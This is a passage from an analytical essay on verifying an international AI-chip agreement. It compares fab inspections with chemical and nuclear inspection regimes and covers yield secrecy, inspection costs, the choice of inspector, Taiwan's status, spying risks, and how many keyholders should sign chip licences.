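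Routine OPCW inspections are cooperative visits to check declarations. British guidance from DESNZ, the energy department, also describes them as a way to build confidence and deter violations. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 OPCW inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, including visits to more than 2,000 industrial sites. This record shows that thousands of companies can accept international inspectors, but it is little evidence of whether inspectors could catch a government that was hiding something.

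Challenge inspections would be better evidence, but no state appears ever to have requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes after a chemical attack in Douma. Britain has rehearsed challenge inspections at government sites, with a focus on protecting secrets. According to the Office of Justice Programs, a British official shared the lessons at an international workshop, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies published the proceedings. Rehearsals can show whether the procedures work, but the host in a rehearsal isn't trying to conceal a real violation.

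Some members have also narrowed what inspectors can do. The United States ratified on the condition that samples from American sites stay in American laboratories, and its law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Even without such limits, the OPCW reported about five years after the convention took effect that sampling and analysis had played a smaller part in inspections than expected. A chip agreement would need to decide early whether dies could leave the host country, because few places have the equipment to examine them properly.

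The OPCW has a more encouraging record on lesser problems. The UN's disarmament research institute finds that the OPCW has successfully managed a range of cases in which members fell short of their obligations, using responses from informal clarification to technical help (UNIDIR, 2023). A chip inspectorate would need similar ways to deal with problems such as a missing wafer carrier before accusing a government of cheating.

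### When secrecy hides the evidence

Secrecy and detection conflict most directly over yield. A fab that finishes 10,000 wafers a month can hide 6,300 working dies by understating its yield by one percentage point. Inspectors therefore want the true yield, but competitors could use it to estimate the fab's costs, and customers could use it to bargain over prices.

A sealed counter could check that all dies are accounted for without displaying the yield. It would add up the working and rejected dies, compare the total with the number of dies on the wafers, and show a green light if they matched or a red light if they didn't, as with the 6,300 missing dies.

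Inspectors could still work out the yield from other records, though. Suppose that the chip register shows 157,500 new two-die chips in a month when everything balances. Anyone who also knows that the wafers held 630,000 dies can calculate:

157,500 × 2 ÷ 630,000 = 50%

The inspectorate could give the two figures to separate teams and let only a sealed computer combine them. It could also release totals for several products or a whole quarter at a time, which would hide each month's yield. But if nobody compared the figures for three months, a fab that understated its yield by one percentage point would hide 18,900 dies before the first check.

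Inspectors can learn a lot even from pass-or-fail answers if they can keep changing the question. They could ask whether the yield is above 50 percent, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 25 or 75 percent. Each answer halves the range, so seven questions would fix the yield to within one percentage point, because 2⁷ = 128. An agreement would have to set the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them. That would protect the fab but make it harder to follow up odd results, which is often how auditors find fraud.

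A domestic regulator doesn't need most of these measures. Governments already hold companies' tax records and merger plans, and a regulator could look at yields directly under similar secrecy laws. Rival states would probably have to rely on the sealed counter and accept the risk that its fixed checks would miss a clever violation.

### What inspections would cost

Direct inspection costs seem manageable as long as production doesn't stop. In 2023, Baker compared them with those of the IAEA, which carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Weekly visits to 20 fabs would be 1,040 inspections a year, just over a third as many.

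Baker's detailed estimates concern chips in data centres. Baker conservatively assumed that the world might have 2.5 billion of them. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation, inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 chips a year if the violation involved 100,000 chips, or 580,000 if it involved 10,000. With today's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, the same formula gives about 4,600 inspections a year for a 10,000-chip violation. For comparison, the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year.

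Interruptions would also be small by Baker's estimate. Nuclear energy makes up 0.4 percent of the world economy, and Baker assumed that inspections cost each nuclear plant two days of production a year:

0.4% × 2 ÷ 365 = 0.002% of world output

For AI chips, Baker assumed that inspectors examined 0.023 percent of them a year and that each examination put 100 chips out of use for a day. Even if AI chips produced the entire world's output, the loss would be:

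0.023% × 100 ÷ 365 = 0.006% of world output

This is three times the nuclear figure, but we can learn almost nothing about fabs from it. Baker assumed that inspectors could check a fab's output without interrupting production, for example by monitoring what goes into and comes out of its machines, and warned that costs could otherwise be much higher.

A lot of revenue depends on that assumption. TSMC took in about $120 billion in 2025, and about three-quarters of its wafer revenue came from 7-nanometre and newer processes. Its advanced plants therefore earned roughly $90 billion that year, or $250 million a day. If five sites earned equal shares of that, stopping one for a day would cost about $50 million in sales. TSMC's revenue has been growing quickly, so the current figure is probably higher.

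For the smaller fab in the earlier examples, 10,000 wafers a month is about 330 a day. At an assumed price of $18,000 a wafer, a day's output would sell for about $6 million. The chip designer could lose far more. If half the dies worked, those wafers would yield about 5,200 two-die chips, and at $30,000 each:

5,200 × $30,000 = $156 million

A stoppage can also ruin wafers, because some production steps must follow each other within hours, before the exposed surface degrades. If it ruined 5 percent of the 30,000 wafers in process, the fab would lose up to $27 million of future sales, more than four times a day's revenue. A nuclear-style annual stocktake that closed the same fab for one to two weeks would cost $42 million to $84 million, not counting ruined wafers.

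Inspectors are cheap compared with lost production. Keeping ten on duty at all times takes about 50 staff, to cover shifts and holidays, so twenty fabs would need 1,000. At an assumed $300,000 each, including travel and overheads, they would cost $300 million a year, slightly more than one day of TSMC's advanced production is worth. If chip companies paid through a levy on ten million AI chips a year, the levy would be $30 per chip. Spending heavily on staff, cameras and sealed counters would therefore be worthwhile if it prevented even short stoppages.

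These figures leave out research on sensors that rivals would trust, laboratories for examining dies, and delays in approving designs and masks. The delays may matter most to companies, because a three-month wait for approval loses them three months of sales.

### Choosing an inspector

| Inspector | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Legal powers and experience with company secrets | Rivals may think that it protects its own industry |
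| Chip designer's auditors | Knowledge of the chip and existing access to the foundry | Their employer may profit from a violation |
| Rival states | A strong motive to find cheating | An equally strong motive to steal secrets |
| International body | Findings that many countries could accept | Slow decisions, and more governments that could leak |

A national regulator is the natural choice to inspect fabs under a domestic mandate. The designer's auditors could do much of the routine work, such as checking masks and test results, while the regulator repeated a random sample of their checks. The auditors shouldn't have sole responsibility, because the designer might benefit from selling chips without the mechanism. They also have no reason to see other customers' production, so they couldn't check that a second product on the same line was what the fab claimed.

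Harack and colleagues distinguish two ways to verify an agreement between states. In direct verification, another state or an international body inspects the activity itself, while in indirect verification it relies on a domestic regulator. Direct verification gives more reliable information, but inspected states tend to prefer indirect verification because it keeps foreigners away from their secrets. Countries use the indirect approach in civil aviation, where an international organisation checks whether national authorities enforce common standards. That works when governments want safe aircraft, but it would be much weaker for chip fabs if the government itself wanted the hidden chips.

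Harack and colleagues also describe peer certification, in which countries send experts to examine one another. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, uses such teams. A team inspecting a fab could include one expert chosen by the host country and one chosen by its rival, so that neither country controlled the report. But peer reviews that happen every few years can't replace daily wafer counts.

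An international body with neutral staff seems the best choice for inspections inside a rival's fab. Rival governments could inspect the body's instruments, help pick the samples and watch tests in a neutral laboratory without entering the clean room. They would still have to trust the staff, and people with enough experience of leading-edge chipmaking mostly come from a few companies and countries. Samsung, for example, wouldn't want a former TSMC engineer inspecting its fab, because the engineer would understand it very well.

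The inspection body could start with limited powers. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. International inspections to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons covered research reactors before they covered every declared nuclear site, and Washington and Moscow inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. A trial at one willing fab, limited to wafer counts and mask checks, could show whether the secrecy rules work before an agreement depends on them.

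### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most leading-edge chips, but it isn't a member of the United Nations, and most governments don't recognise it as a state. China claims Taiwan and would object to any treaty that Taiwan signed as a country. Taiwan would be unlikely to accept a treaty that China signed on its behalf, or to let officials from Beijing into TSMC's plants. Taiwanese law also protects advanced chipmaking processes as national technology.

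Nuclear safeguards offer one way to inspect sites in Taiwan without settling its status. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA after the UN recognised the government in Beijing in 1971, but IAEA inspectors have continued to visit its nuclear sites for more than fifty years under an agreement between the agency, Taiwan and the United States. The IAEA describes its relations with the Taiwanese authorities as non-governmental.

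A chip inspectorate could sign a similar technical agreement with Taiwanese authorities, with the United States as a third party. Its reports could refer to plants by company and location instead of naming a country. TSMC could also accept inspection by contract, but a contract alone wouldn't override Taiwanese secrecy law or oblige the government to help.

The precedent is limited because Taiwan had no industry on which the world depended when the nuclear arrangement began. The United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear technology and fuel, and it used the leverage this gave it to stop a secret Taiwanese weapons programme in 1988, after a senior scientist defected. American tools and customers give Washington some leverage over TSMC as well. But a chip agreement would give inspectors access to Taiwan's most valuable industry, and Taiwan would want something in return, possibly a formal role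 in running the inspectorate, which China might refuse.

Taiwan can't join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's inspection body, the OPCW, doesn't inspect Taiwanese plants, and members restrict trade in some chemicals with Taiwan as a non-member. Leaving Taiwan out of a chip agreement would do far more damage, since most of the production that inspectors needed to count would be there. Negotiators would have to settle Taiwan's role before the rest of the agreement could work.

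### Spying and control of the mechanism

Governments have reason to fear that inspectors will spy. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could likewise demand a challenge inspection for reasons unrelated to the agreement. It would help to limit the number of such demands and to have the inspectorate, rather than the state that raised the suspicion, choose the team.

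The records would be worth stealing even if every inspector were honest, because fab logs contain company secrets and the chip register could show where a country's armed forces keep their computers. States have accepted similar exposure before. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest methods that would let a verifier monitor the hardware without knowing exactly where it is.

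Whoever controls the mechanism could do more harm than a spy. For example, a government that controls licences could threaten to shut down another country's data centres over an unrelated trade dispute. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could hold back innovation and concentrate information and power. They urge particular caution with mechanisms that also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

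Harack and colleagues compare three options for who controls the licensing system. If the inspected state runs it under observation, that state can leave the agreement and keep using its chips. If the verifier runs it, the state has more to lose by leaving, but also by quarrelling with the verifier. Control can also be split among several keyholders, but if all of them must sign, each has a veto.

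The number of signatures needed matters because an expiring licence stops the chip when the keyholders do nothing. Suppose that there are five keyholders:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals that would shut down the chips | Keyholders who could license a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | All 5 together |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Any 3 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | Any 2 |

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to license forbidden use but easier to force a shutdown for political reasons. If states fear a shutdown more than forbidden use, they should require few signatures and choose keyholders who are unlikely to help the same violator. They could also issue licences that last several months, which would leave time to resolve a dispute but let a violator keep working for longer.

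*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that programmable safeguards attached to AI chips could make oversight more private, transparent and multilateral. The safeguards' rules can be changed later, which is useful when AI develops quickly, but whoever can change them could turn a system for checking large training runs into one for monitoring ordinary users. An agreement could require all members to approve any expansion of the rules. It could also leave a remote off-switch out of the approved design if location reports were enough.
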